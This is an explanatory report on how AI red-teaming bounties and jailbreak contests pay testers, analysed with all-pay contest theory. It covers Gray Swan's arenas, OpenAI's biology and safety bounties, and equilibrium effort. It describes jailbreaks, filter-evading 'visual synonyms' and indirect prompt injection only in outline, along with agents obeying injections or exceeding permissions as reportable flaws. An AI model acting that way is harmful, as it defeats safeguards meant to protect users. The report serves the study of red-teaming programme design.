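# Can All-Pay Contest Design Reduce Duplicate and Low-Quality Submissions in AI Red-Teaming Bounties?

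## What is an all-pay contest, and what does a red-teaming bounty pay for?

In red-teaming, people test an AI system by trying to make it break its rules. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines it in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as an organised search for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and together with the system's developers. The name comes from military war games in which American "blue teams" fought "red teams" that played the enemy. Computer security specialists adopted it for staged break-ins, and AI testers borrowed it from them, according to *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, an analysis from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

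Much red-teaming of language models involves searching for jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output or take actions its developer meant to prevent, such as giving instructions for building a weapon. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests with little or no change, so an attacker who has one does not have to start over for each request.

AI companies have their own red teams and also bring in outside testers. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for using outsiders. They discover new risks, as when testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice. They stress-test existing safeguards. They know fields in which the company may have no expert, such as medicine, law or the politics of a region. Their assessments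 are also more credible because they have less of a stake in the product.

Some of these outsiders work for a fee. In a bounty, the sponsor (the company or platform running the programme) instead rewards people for the issues they find and pays no base salary, according to a 2023 report by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Software firms have long run "bug bounties" on this principle. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on how people report flaws in AI systems, lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers that have extended them to AI. Bounties appeal to sponsors because they pay for findings instead of hours, but testers aren't paid for a search that finds nothing or finds only what somebody else has already reported.

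### When a bounty is a contest

Suppose three people each spend a day trying to jailbreak a model, and each could have earned $200 elsewhere that day. The sponsor gives $1,000 to whoever submits the best jailbreak. Compared with working elsewhere, the winner is $800 ahead and the other two are each $200 behind. In an all-pay contest like this one, every entrant bears the cost of effort, but only some receive a prize.

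The economist Ron Siegel gave the idea a general form. In the model of Siegel (2008), in *All-Pay Contests*, each player chooses a costly score, and the players with the highest scores win one prize each. What makes the game all-pay is that players make irreversible investments before they know the outcome. In the simplest version, player i's expected payoff is

uᵢ = PᵢV − cᵢ

where Pᵢ is the probability that i wins, V is the value of the prize and cᵢ is the cost of i's effort. The cost stands outside the probability, because the player bears it either way. If only the winner had to bear it, as in an ordinary sealed-bid auction, the payoff would be Pᵢ(V − cᵢ). For three evenly matched people the difference is considerable. Each expects about $133 from the all-pay version ($333 less $200) and about $267 from the other (a third of $800). Chawla, Hartline and Sivan (2011), in *Optimal Crowdsourcing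 Contests*, apply the same reasoning to online competitions for designs, code or answers, where entrants have to do the work before they can enter it.

Not every red-teaming bounty is an all-pay contest, even though every tester works before learning whether they will be paid. In a contest, a tester's payment also depends on how others perform. Suppose the sponsor in the example instead pays $500 to each person whose jailbreak meets a published standard. Someone who searches all day and finds nothing is still $200 worse off, but would be just as badly off if nobody else had taken part.

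Under almost any bounty, a tester's effort is sunk, meaning the tester cannot recover it. Sponsors can reduce this risk a little. Anthropic, for instance, gave its testers a form of model access that did not use up credits, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports, but the testers still risked their time. A bounty is a contest if and only if a tester's pay can change when other people's submissions change and the tester's own stay the same. Contest theory's predictions about rivalry, including the prediction that competitors may together put in effort worth as much as the prize, require this dependence on other people's submissions and do not follow from sunk effort alone.

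### Five ways to pay

Most bounties use one of five payment rules or a mixture of them. The table illustrates them with three imaginary testers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, who each spend a day worth $200. A judge scores their jailbreaks at 50, 30 and 20. Ana and Ben exploited the same weakness, and Ben reported it first. Chloe found a different one. All three jailbreaks meet the sponsor's minimum standard.

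| Rule | Payoff to tester i | Terms in the example | Net result for Ana, Ben, Chloe | Sponsor pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | uᵢ = V·Wᵢ − cᵢ, where Wᵢ is 1 for the top score and 0 otherwise | $1,000 prize | +$800, −$200, −$200 | $1,000 |
| Rank-order prizes | uᵢ = v(rᵢ) − cᵢ, where rᵢ is i's rank and v(r) the prize for rank r | $600, $300, $100 | +$400, +$100, −$100 | $1,000 |
| Proportional-share contest | uᵢ = V·sᵢ/(s₁ + … + sₙ) − cᵢ, where sᵢ is i's score | $1,000 pool | +$300, +$100, $0 | $1,000 |
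| First-finder rule | uᵢ = b·fᵢ − cᵢ, where fᵢ counts the flaws that i was first to report | $500 per flaw | −$200, +$300, +$300 | $1,000 |
| Fixed-price bounty | uᵢ = b·mᵢ − cᵢ, where mᵢ counts i's submissions that meet the standard | $500 per submission | +$300, +$300, +$300 | $1,500 |

A winner-takes-all contest is a rank-order contest in which every prize except the first is zero. *The effect of competition in contests* (2024) covers both by defining a player's payoff as the prize for their rank minus the cost of their effort. *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020) also connects winner-takes-all to proportional sharing. For two players with performances y₁ and y₂, it gives the first player's share of the prize as y₁ʳ/(y₁ʳ + y₂ʳ), where the exponent r measures how sharply reward responds to performance. If the performances are 60 and 40,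 the better player gets 60% of the prize when r = 1, about 69% when r = 2, and about 98% when r = 10. As r grows without limit, the better player's share approaches 100%, however small their lead.

The first-finder rule rewards the first tester to find a flaw, rather than the one with the highest score. Each flaw is a separate race, so testers compete only when they find the same one. A tester who is alone on a flaw earns the same as under a fixed price. OpenAI used this rule in its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear all five of its test questions.

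The fixed-price bounty is the only type that is not a contest, because a tester's pay does not depend on rivals' work. The price can still rise with the breadth and detail of the tester's own work. Anthropic's scheme in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for example, had a maximum reward of $35,000 and multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each additional model response that came close enough in detail to what an unprotected model would give.

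The three rules based on scores can pay more for a duplicate than for a new finding. Under winner-takes-all, Ana collects the whole prize for a weakness that Ben had already reported, while Chloe, the only person to find the second weakness, ends with a loss. Rank-order prizes and proportional shares give Chloe something, but still pay her the least. A sponsor could fix this by including novelty in the score, but would then need a way to measure it. The fixed price pays in full for every duplicate. If thirty people had sent in working jailbreaks based on Ana and Ben's flaw, the sponsor would owe $15,000 for it. Under the first-finder rule, it would owe $500, and the other twenty-nine testers would get nothing for their work.

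Siegel's model needs a correction before it is applied to jailbreaks, because it assumes that spending more directly raises a player's score, while a tester can only buy attempts. In *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026), each player pays a cost per draw, sees how good the draw is and decides whether to try again, so both the final score and the total cost depend partly on luck. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023), which includes bug bounties among its cases, simplifies the choice further. A person either searches, at a private cost, or stays out, and each searcher finds the object with probability q. If several people find it, one of them, picked at random, receives the prize. With q at one half and a $1,000 prize, a lone searcher expects $500 before costs. If one rival also searches, that falls to $375, because a quarter of the time both succeed and only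 one gets the money. Both models are closer to red-teaming than Siegel's, but *Crowdsearch* has a single object to find, and a language model may have many flaws.

### Submissions, flaws and three kinds of waste

A submission is what a tester sends in, typically the input, the model's response and some explanation. A flaw is the underlying weakness in the model or its safeguards, and many different submissions may exploit the same one. For example, Ahmad and colleagues report that testers of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E found a category of "visual synonyms", words standing in for forbidden ones, that got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures. OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. A tester could have submitted any number of prompts of that type, but for most purposes they would all have shown the same flaw.

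A duplicate is a submission that exploits a flaw already reported, even if its text is entirely different. Sponsors see only the submissions, so they have to use judgement to infer the flaws behind them. As a rough test, two submissions exploit the same flaw if a single repair would stop both attacks.

Duplicates do have some value. Rethink Priorities points out that the frequency of each type of submission can show a developer which attacks people find easiest. It also reports a researcher's suggestion that future contests ask each entrant for a portfolio of examples of one specific issue. Such a portfolio helps show the extent of a flaw without forty people each expecting payment for the same examples.

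Three kinds of waste follow from all this:

- **Overlapping search.** Testers spend time looking where others are already looking. The loss begins before anyone submits anything, and much of it never reaches the sponsor's records, since people who find nothing usually send nothing. Testers bear it at first. The sponsor feels it later, if they stay away or hold out for larger rewards.
- **Submissions that show nothing useful.** A model may break a rule without any consequence worth repairing. OpenAI (2026), announcing its public Safety Bug Bounty in March, gave as examples jailbreaks that produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine, and ruled them out.
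- **Triage.** Someone working for the sponsor has to check, group and rate whatever arrives, including everything that earns no payment.

OpenAI's 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest drew 1,500 entries for 20 prizes of $500 in credits, according to Rethink Priorities. It asked for feedback on problematic outputs in general, not specifically jailbreaks. If each entry took ten minutes to read, reading them all would take 250 hours, and at any wage above $40 an hour that would cost more than the $10,000 in prizes. One researcher felt that the entries supplied more examples of known problems but gave OpenAI's staff no valuable updates, and blamed this mainly on mistakes in the contest's setup. That is one person's impression, and OpenAI has not published the entries.

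A red-teaming sponsor can use every entry that reveals a new flaw, whether or not its author wins anything, so a losing contestant's effort is not necessarily wasted. Chawla and colleagues treat losing contestants' effort as wasted, which is right for a sponsor who will use one logo or one algorithm and discard the rest. In the example, Chloe's work was useful to the sponsor under all five rules.

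### What the sponsor wants

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red-teaming, observes that the field lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. From existing practice it infers that the main objective is coverage, a comprehensive view of the "harm surface" of a system. For a bounty with a limited budget, a workable version of that aim is as many distinct, serious flaws as possible per dollar:

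value for money = (sum of w over the distinct flaws reported) / (payments + k·n)

Here w is a weight for the seriousness of each flaw, n is the number of submissions and k is the cost of triaging one of them. A second report of the same flaw adds k to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. This slightly undervalues duplicates, since their frequency can be informative. The ratio is useful only for comparing programmes of similar size, because otherwise a sponsor who bought one cheap flaw and then closed the programme might score best.

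Contest theorists usually study other objectives. *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* (2025) lists total effort, maximum effort and the total effort of the top few contestants as the widely studied ones. Chawla and colleagues maximise the quality of the single best submission. Gersbach and colleagues maximise the probability that at least one searcher finds the object, which is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ when k people search independently and each finds it with probability q (here k is the number of people, not a cost).

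None of these measures accounts for duplication. Suppose three testers each work for a day and each submit a jailbreak scoring 50. They might all have exploited the same flaw, or they might have exploited three different flaws of equal seriousness. In both cases, total effort is three days, the best entry scores 50, and somebody has found something. But in the second case the sponsor learns three times as much for the same outlay. Total effort is a reasonable proxy for the sponsor's aim when testers are spread thinly over many undiscovered flaws, but it becomes a worse one as more testers converge on the same flaws.

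Some sponsors do want a single find. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that its private biology programme would pay $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that beats a predefined biosafety challenge. If the main purpose is to learn whether such a jailbreak exists, the probability of at least one success is close to the right measure, and a second success matters mainly if it works in a different way.

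## Which AI red-teaming programmes already work like all-pay contests?

Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, runs the competitions that come closest to all-pay contests. In its 2025 challenge, every part of the prize money depended partly on what other entrants did. OpenAI's biology bounties began as races that reserved the full reward for the first success. The standing bounties at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are closer to price lists. They become contests only where the sponsor refuses to pay for a finding it already has.

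Gray Swan tests models for developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since September 2024 it has also run the Arena, a website where members of the public compete for prize money by getting AI models to break their rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. The company calls a successful attack a "break".

### Races and shared pools in Gray Swan's early arenas

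In the first competition, the *Ultimate Jailbreaking Arena* (2024), Gray Swan offered $40,000 for jailbreaking 25 anonymous models. For each model, the first person to get it to comply with three harmful requests won $1,000, or $2,000 if it was one of the last five to be jailbroken. These prizes totalled $30,000, and the other $10,000 was for the ten people who jailbroke the most models, with speed breaking ties.

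The $30,000 was split across 25 separate races, one for each model. Whoever came second on a model got no bounty for it, even with a different method, while the winner could use the same method to win again on the next model. This resembles the first-finder rule, except that Gray Swan applied it to models rather than flaws. Gray Swan also gave each entrant the models in a random order, which would have spread entrants across the models at the start, though anyone could skip ahead.

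The competition was to stay open until at least ten people had broken every model. Gray Swan also wanted to rank the models by how hard they were to break, and repeated successes help with that. A tenth success would be of little use to a sponsor looking only for new flaws.

A second $40,000 arena asked entrants to make five AI assistants help with harmful tasks. Gray Swan split the money four ways: $10,000 for the 20 people with the most jailbreaks, $15,000 in shared pools, $5,000 for newcomers, and a $10,000 "speed" pool. To draw on the speed pool, an entrant needed at least one jailbreak on each of the five models. The nth payout was

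max(50, 1000 × 0.85ⁿ⁻¹ + T/5)

in dollars, where n is the payout's place in the sequence and T is the number of minutes since the previous payout. The first term starts at $1,000 and shrinks by 15% with every payout. The second adds 20 cents a minute, or $12 an hour, for as long as nobody claims. No payout falls below $50. Two examples:

- The fifth person qualifies one hour after the fourth. The payout is 1000 × 0.85⁴ + 60/5 = 522.01 + 12 = $534.01.
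- The twentieth person qualifies ten hours after the nineteenth. The payout is 1000 × 0.85¹⁹ + 600/5 = 45.60 + 120 = $165.60. If the gap had been only ten minutes, the formula would have given $47.60 and the $50 minimum would have applied.

The next payout therefore shrinks when people succeed quickly and recovers when they don't, so Gray Swan did not have to guess in advance how hard the models would be to jailbreak. Entrants also had reason to submit a finished set of jailbreaks promptly. Suppose the person in the first example waits another hour. The payout rises by $12 if nobody else claims, but falls by $90, to about $444, if a rival claims just before the hour is up. Waiting lowers the expected payout once the chance of a rival's claim exceeds about 12%.

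Contest theorists would call this a rank-order contest in which finishing time decides rank and the prizes adjust during the contest. The formula does not depend on method, so the fifth person could have used the same method as the first four and still collected $534.

In this arena, Gray Swan set aside a shared pool of $3,000 for each model and divided it in proportion to successes on that model. Each success would be worth $10 on a model with 300 successes and $300 on a harder model with only ten. Crowding on an easy model therefore lowers the pay there without changing it elsewhere, which gives entrants a reason to move to harder models. Entrants still have no added incentive to switch from one flaw to another within the same model.

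### The 2025 Agent Red-Teaming Challenge

By March 2025 Gray Swan had moved from chatbots to agents, AI systems that use tools and take actions. The month-long *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* had prize money of $171,800 from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. New target behaviours and models arrived in four waves. A panel of AI judges gave instant verdicts on submissions, and entrants could appeal to human experts. Gray Swan combined several pay rules:

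| Part of the prize money | Amount | Who could win it | Pay rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards for total breaks | $86,000 | Top 40 in wave 1 and again in wave 2, top 60 in wave 3, top 100 overall | Rank-order prizes |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | Everyone with a break, in proportion to their number of breaks | Proportional share |
| First-break bounties | $25,800 | $300 for the first person to break a model on all of a wave's target behaviours | Race |
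| Over-refusals | $10,000 | $500 for each of the 20 people who found the most cases of models refusing harmless requests | Rank-order prizes |
| First-time breakers | $5,000 | $100 for each of the first 50 new users to score a break | Fixed price until the places run out |

Rank determined how 56% of the prize money was awarded, counting the over-refusal prizes. The newcomers' prizes were the least contest-like, since the fiftieth newcomer earned as much as the first and rivals mattered only when the places ran out. The ten people with the most breaks could also skip ahead in the queue for job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI. For people who wanted to work in the field, this may have been a stronger reason to compete for rank than the cash.

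The shared pools are proportional-share contests in which an entrant's score is their number of breaks. Gray Swan put $15,000 into one pool for waves 1 and 2, and $15,000 into each of waves 3 and 4. In its example, 3,000 breaks in the first pool would make each worth $5. It counted only the first 15,000 breaks. If that cap applied to each pool separately, each counted break was worth at least $1. The actual payout per counted break was probably closer to $1 than to $5, because Gray Swan (2025) later reported 62,000 successful breaks.

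This version lost the feature that had steered people towards harder models. Every break in a pool had the same value, however long the model took to break, and the first-break bounty was $300 for every model. People near the top of the leaderboard still had to attack the hard models once they had broken the easy ones, but someone with only a few evenings to spare would have done best to look for the weakest model in each wave.

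Gray Swan's main defence against repeats was to let each user score only once for each combination of target model and forbidden behaviour. With 22 models and 44 behaviours, a single entrant could score at most 968 times. Gray Swan stated this limit under the leaderboards, but the pools would hardly have worked without it, since anyone could have drained them by repeatedly submitting one working attack.

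The limit stops one kind of repetition and leaves two others alone:

- **The same flaw on many pairs.** If one trick gets 20 models to perform ten behaviours each, its author scores 200 breaks. At $5 a break, that is $1,000 for what may be a single flaw.
- **The same flaw from many people.** If 100 entrants use that trick on the same pair, all 100 of them score.

The limit also has a drawback, since the only kind of variety it rewards is breadth of effect. Someone who has broken a pair once gets nothing for breaking it again by an unrelated route, even though the second attack would reveal another flaw. Three different flaws in one pair therefore earn a third as much as one flaw that works on three pairs. A developer might accept this because a flaw that works on many models and behaviours is usually more serious.

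The pools protect the sponsor's budget from duplicates at the other entrants' expense. Suppose the first pool stands at 3,000 breaks, of which Ana has 200, all from one trick. Ben independently finds the same trick and adds 200 breaks. The value of a break falls from $5 to about $4.69. Ben receives $937.50, of which $62.50 comes out of Ana's share and $875 out of everyone else's. Chloe, who has a single break from a flaw nobody else noticed, loses about 31 cents of her $5. The sponsor pays the same $15,000 as before and has learned almost nothing new.

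Chloe would not have received the $5 anyway, because Gray Swan paid only users who had earned at least $100 across all prize types and carried smaller balances over to future competitions. A minimum like this avoids sending thousands of tiny payments. At $5 a break, it also means that an entrant with no other prizes needs 20 breaks to be paid, which is easier with one broadly effective trick than with 20 separate discoveries.

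By contrast, only one person could win the $300 first-break bounty for a given model in a given wave, so Ben's late copy would have earned him nothing from it. But these bounties made up only 15% of the money, and they rewarded a complete set of breaks on a model. An entrant who found a flaw first but could not break the last behaviour in the wave would lose the bounty to a slower rival who broke them all.

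Gray Swan required variety only in over-refusals, where each participant's entries had to be "meaningfully distinct from each other", whatever the model or behaviour. The rule applied only within one person's entries, and Gray Swan set no equivalent condition for breaks. On *Test Safety at Scale*, its page for prospective sponsors, the company promises that participants "are incentivized to find what's novel". In the 2025 challenge, that incentive was only indirect, because a known trick that still worked paid as well as a new one. New behaviours every week gave participants new problems to work on, and they had to invent new tricks when a model resisted the known ones.

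Gray Swan put more weight on originality in a much smaller contest held around the DEF CON hacker conference in 2025. It offered four $250 prizes for attacks that impressed a panel of judges, and told entrants that "the more interesting your attack, the better". This is still an all-pay contest, with the judges' opinion as the score, and a dull copy of a known attack would presumably lose. However, people have to read the entries, which is manageable in a contest this small but would be much harder with 62,000 breaks.

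Other organisers have used ranked competitions. The GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, ranked entrants in its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* by their number of successful tasks. It broke ties by higher success rate, then by earlier finish. The success-rate tie-break gives entrants a mild reason not to flood the system with guesses, whereas Gray Swan's first tie-break was speed. Microsoft ran the LLMail-Inject contest from December 2024 to February 2025, in which researchers attacked specific defences, according to *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025).

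### The 2026 relaunch and Indirect Prompt Injection Black

Gray Swan launched a redesigned Arena on October 20, 2026, together with a challenge called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent comes across while working, such as a web page, an email or a code repository. The prize money was $300,000, about 75% more than in the 2025 challenge, and Gray Swan called it the company's "largest-ever prize pool". Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the AI developer Reflection sponsored the challenge. Gray Swan planned to release new attack scenarios each week through November 2.

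The challenge followed several smaller rounds, which Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) dates to the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and then April, June, July and August. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who studied one of the earlier competitions, include staff of Gray Swan, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American government institutes that test AI. Some of the people who study the submissions therefore work for the organisations whose models they test.

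Reflection describes Indirect Prompt Injection Black as a three-week public bug bounty on "production agent harnesses", the software that connects a model to its tools in real products. Neither Reflection nor Kahn explains how Gray Swan divided the $300,000, or whether a repeated attack could earn a share of it. The payment rule can't be inferred from the label "bug bounty", because Gray Swan has used "bounty" for races, shared pools and speed prizes. Gray Swan may have combined leaderboards and pools again, as it did in the 2025 challenge, but this is a guess.

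Kahn reports that Gray Swan requires a human participant to drive each AI agent, and excludes anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent from that competition and future ones. In 2025 the company had banned automated tools outright and required entrants to write every submission by hand. Under both rules, a person has to spend time on the attack, so entering still takes the effort that an all-pay contest assumes.

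The number of serious rivals may be falling. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacks on agents take far more technical skill than attacks on chatbots did, and that fewer people are both able and willing to do the work. The Arena's Discord community had held at about 15,000 members, but only because the company worked to keep them engaged. The new site has beginners' challenges, training certificates and a way for top performers to join Gray Swan's paid assignments. Gray Swan would have less reason to recruit like this if its contests were overcrowded, though a large community can still contain few people capable of winning.

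Besides the contest, Reflection commissioned 1,000 hours of red-teaming from the firm Handshake and 500 hours from another firm, Mercor. Paying by the hour moved the risk of a fruitless search from the testers to Reflection.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI's biology bounties have been smaller and more selective. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single universal jailbreak prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of OpenAI's questions about biological and chemical dangers in a fresh chat. The first team to get all ten answered using several different prompts would receive $10,000, and OpenAI might grant smaller sums for partial successes. Applications closed on September 15, 2025, and testing began the next day. OpenAI invited testers from a vetted list, considered other applicants with relevant experience, and required all participants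 to keep their work confidential.

OpenAI opened applications for its GPT-5.5 challenge on April 23, 2026 and kept the $25,000 prize for the first universal jailbreak. The challenge was narrower, with five biology questions, and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI dropped the separate $10,000 prize for a team with several prompts, so any award for less than a universal jailbreak was at its discretion.

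In July 2026, OpenAI turned the scheme into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. The programme covered GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 until July 27, and only GPT-5.6 after that. Testers still apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The earlier terms offered the reward for the first universal jailbreak, but OpenAI now offers it for "a universal jailbreak".

That difference in wording could decide whether the programme is a contest. Suppose ten testers take part and each has an independent 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. If OpenAI pays every success, each tester can expect $5,000 before costs, and OpenAI's expected bill is $50,000. If it pays only the first, it has a 65% chance of paying anyone, so its expected bill falls to about $32,600 and each tester's expected payment to about $3,260. An eleventh tester would reduce the others' expected payments only under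 this second rule. The July announcement does not make clear which rule applies.

At least the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 editions were races. They closely resemble the *Crowdsearch* model of Gersbach and colleagues, except that OpenAI reserved the prize for the earliest finder instead of a randomly chosen one. Selecting testers by application also limits the number of rivals, so each accepted tester has better odds than in an open race with the same prize.

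In these races, OpenAI promised nothing to a second successful tester, whether their jailbreak duplicated the first or relied on a different weakness. Once testers knew that someone else had won, their only incentive to report a new weakness would have been a possible discretionary award, even though OpenAI would need to fix that weakness too.

### Standing bounties

Standing bounties have no closing date or leaderboard. Testers submit reports whenever they find a problem, and the sponsor pays according to its type and severity. OpenAI runs two public ones, one for security and one for safety.

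The security bounty covers vulnerabilities in OpenAI's software. The company raised its rewards in early November 2026, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. A critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. Typical rewards for problems rated medium or worse have more than quadrupled.

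Some of the bonuses depend only on the tester's own work, not on other testers' reports. A high-quality report earns a multiple of the base reward, because a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the bug and see its effects, and a five-tier loyalty scheme pays regular contributors more. OpenAI also plans short campaigns with their own bonus pools for people who test newly launched features. If it divides such a pool among everyone who takes part, that part of the pay would be a contest. The campaigns could also reduce duplicates, since a new feature has few known flaws to rediscover.

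Pogorelec does not mention how OpenAI treats a second report of the same vulnerability. This matters more now that OpenAI is searching for flaws itself. Its engineers use the company's models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities in an effort called Defense Factory, and on November 2 OpenAI announced an internal security sprint with an outside firm, Cathedral. If OpenAI pays only for flaws it did not know about, outside testers are competing with those teams as well as each other, without knowing how far ahead the teams are.

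The November increase applied to security reports. OpenAI's safety bounty mostly rewards cases in which an agent causes material harm, for instance by obeying a prompt injection or exceeding its permissions. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that OpenAI required a problem to recur in at least half of attempts, had rewarded six vulnerabilities, and had paid an average of $250, the minimum, over the previous three months. The essay considers the likeliest explanation to be that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but also mentions low public awareness and stinginess. With so few paid reports, rivalry between testers can hardly have limited their earnings as much as the risk that a report would not qualify.

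The same essay puts Google's top reward at $20,000. The amount depends on the product's importance and the type of problem, and is highest when an AI system takes harmful actions or leaks sensitive data. Google does not pay for jailbreaks that only produce forbidden text. This excludes a large source of repetitive reports, but also any serious jailbreaks among them.

According to the essay, Anthropic's current scheme pays up to $35,000 for "novel" jailbreak techniques that work on a set list of harmful biological questions, and testers need an invitation or a successful application. If Anthropic judges novelty against other people's earlier submissions, a tester can earn nothing because a rival reported the same technique first. The scheme then works as a contest when two testers find the same technique and as a fixed-price bounty otherwise.

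| Programme | Pay rule | Nearest contest model | Treatment of duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, Ultimate Jailbreaking Arena (2024) | $1,000 or $2,000 for the first to break each model; $1,000 for each of the top ten | 25 races plus rank-order prizes | Later breaks of a model earn no bounty but count for rank; one method can win on many models |
| Gray Swan, Harmful AI Assistant arena | $3,000 pool per model; shrinking speed prizes; $500 for each of the top 20; $100 for newcomers | Proportional share, plus rank-order prizes for speed and quantity | No penalty for using a known method; crowding on one model lowers the pay there |
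| Gray Swan, Agent Red-Teaming Challenge (2025) | Leaderboards, shared pools, $300 first-break bounties, smaller prizes | Mainly rank-order, with proportional share and races | One scoring break per user, model and behaviour; the same flaw scores again on other pairs and for other users |
| Gray Swan, DEF CON contest (2025) | Four prizes of $250 for the most interesting attacks | Rank-order, with judges' opinion as the score | Left to the judges |
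| Gray Swan, Indirect Prompt Injection Black (2026) | $300,000 in prizes; division unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI, biology bounties for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak; discretionary partial awards | Race for a single prize (*Crowdsearch*) | No guaranteed pay for any later success, duplicate or not |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty Program (from July 2026) | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak; discretionary partial awards | Race or fixed price, depending on whether later finders get paid | Unclear |
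| OpenAI, security bounty (from November 2026) | Up to $100,000 by severity; up to $172,000 with bonuses | Fixed price; a race for each flaw if only the first report earns money | Unclear |
| OpenAI, safety bounty | Payment per qualifying report, from $250 | As for the security bounty | Unclear |
| Google, AI bounty | Up to $20,000 by product and type of problem | As for OpenAI's security bounty | Unclear; jailbreaks that only produce forbidden text are ineligible |
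| Anthropic, jailbreak bounty | Up to $35,000, depending on what the jailbreak achieves | Fixed price with a first-finder element | Technique must be novel |

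## How much effort does an all-pay contest draw out, and how much of it is lost?

If a sponsor offers ten equally able testers $10,000 for the best jailbreak, the standard contest model predicts that they will together put in effort worth $10,000 on average. About $5,263 of that goes into the best entry and $4,737 into the other nine. Whether the sponsor should count the $4,737 as lost depends on how people find jailbreaks. Effort spent improving one entry doesn't improve the others, but an attempt that might find a jailbreak is equally useful to the sponsor no matter who makes it.

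### Identical testers and one prize

In the standard model, each of n testers chooses an effort worth x dollars, and the highest effort wins the prize V. The testers choose at the same time and know how many rivals they have.

No fixed amount of effort can be an equilibrium, a set of choices that nobody would want to change alone. If all ten testers put in $500, any one of them could win for certain with $501. The same reasoning pushes the amount up until a one-in-ten chance of the prize no longer covers it. At that point a tester does better by staying out. Testers therefore have to be unpredictable. Let F(x) be the probability that a tester puts in x or less. Someone who puts in x beats all n − 1 rivals with probability F(x)ⁿ⁻¹, so their expected profit is

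V·F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ − x

A tester will choose at random among several amounts only if they are all equally profitable. Zero effort never wins and earns nothing, so every other amount must also earn nothing on average. Setting the expression to zero gives

F(x) = (x/V)^(1/(n−1))

Since testers break even on average, their expected efforts must add up to the prize, which makes V/n each. Economists call this rent dissipation. To find the best entry, note that the highest effort is at most x only if all n efforts are, which has probability F(x)ⁿ = (x/V)^(n/(n−1)). The average of that distribution is V·n/(2n−1). For a $10,000 prize:

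| Testers | Average effort per tester | Total effort | Effort in the best entry | Effort in all the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $6,667 | $3,333 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $5,263 | $4,737 |
| 50 | $200 | $10,000 | $5,051 | $4,949 |

Effort is spread very unevenly around these averages. With ten testers, each has an even chance of putting in less than $20 and only a 7% chance of putting in more than $5,000. A large single prize can therefore attract many token entries and a few serious ones, even when all testers are equally able. The total also varies, with a standard deviation of about $6,500, based on the variances in *Agent Failures in All-Pay Auctions* (Lewenberg, Lev and colleagues, 2017). In laboratory versions of the game, people often bid more than the theory predicts, and their total spending exceeds the prize.

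This is also only one of many equilibria. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) showed in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that a contest with three or more identical players has infinitely many others, in which some players are more likely than others to put in nothing. At the extreme, two people compete and everyone else puts in nothing. Total effort averages V in every equilibrium, and each player's expected profit is zero.

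According to Lewenberg and colleagues, one reason to enter a contest that would otherwise have an expected profit of zero is that rivals may not turn up. Suppose three testers register for the $10,000 prize and each has a 50% chance of taking part. Each participant then has a one-in-four chance of facing no competition and an expected profit of $2,500, while total effort falls to $5,000. With ten such testers, the expected profit is only about $20 and total effort is back to roughly $9,890. Uncertain turnout therefore matters mainly in small, invitation-only programmes.

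### When some testers are better than others

Differences in ability also let the stronger tester profit. Suppose the best tester can do in an hour what the second-best does in two, everyone else is slower still, and all of them know this. Baye and colleagues restate an earlier result that only the top two compete in this case. With a $10,000 prize, each puts in $2,500 of effort on average, but the stronger tester wins three times out of four and expects a profit of $5,000. On average, the sponsor gets work that the stronger tester could have produced alone for $3,750, compared with $10,000 worth from two testers of that ability. According to *On the Efficiency of All-Pay Mechanisms* (2015), the best entry in such a contest is worth, on average, at least half of what the prize is worth to the second-strongest player. Measured at the stronger tester's costs, that minimum is $2,500 here, and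 the actual average is about $2,917.

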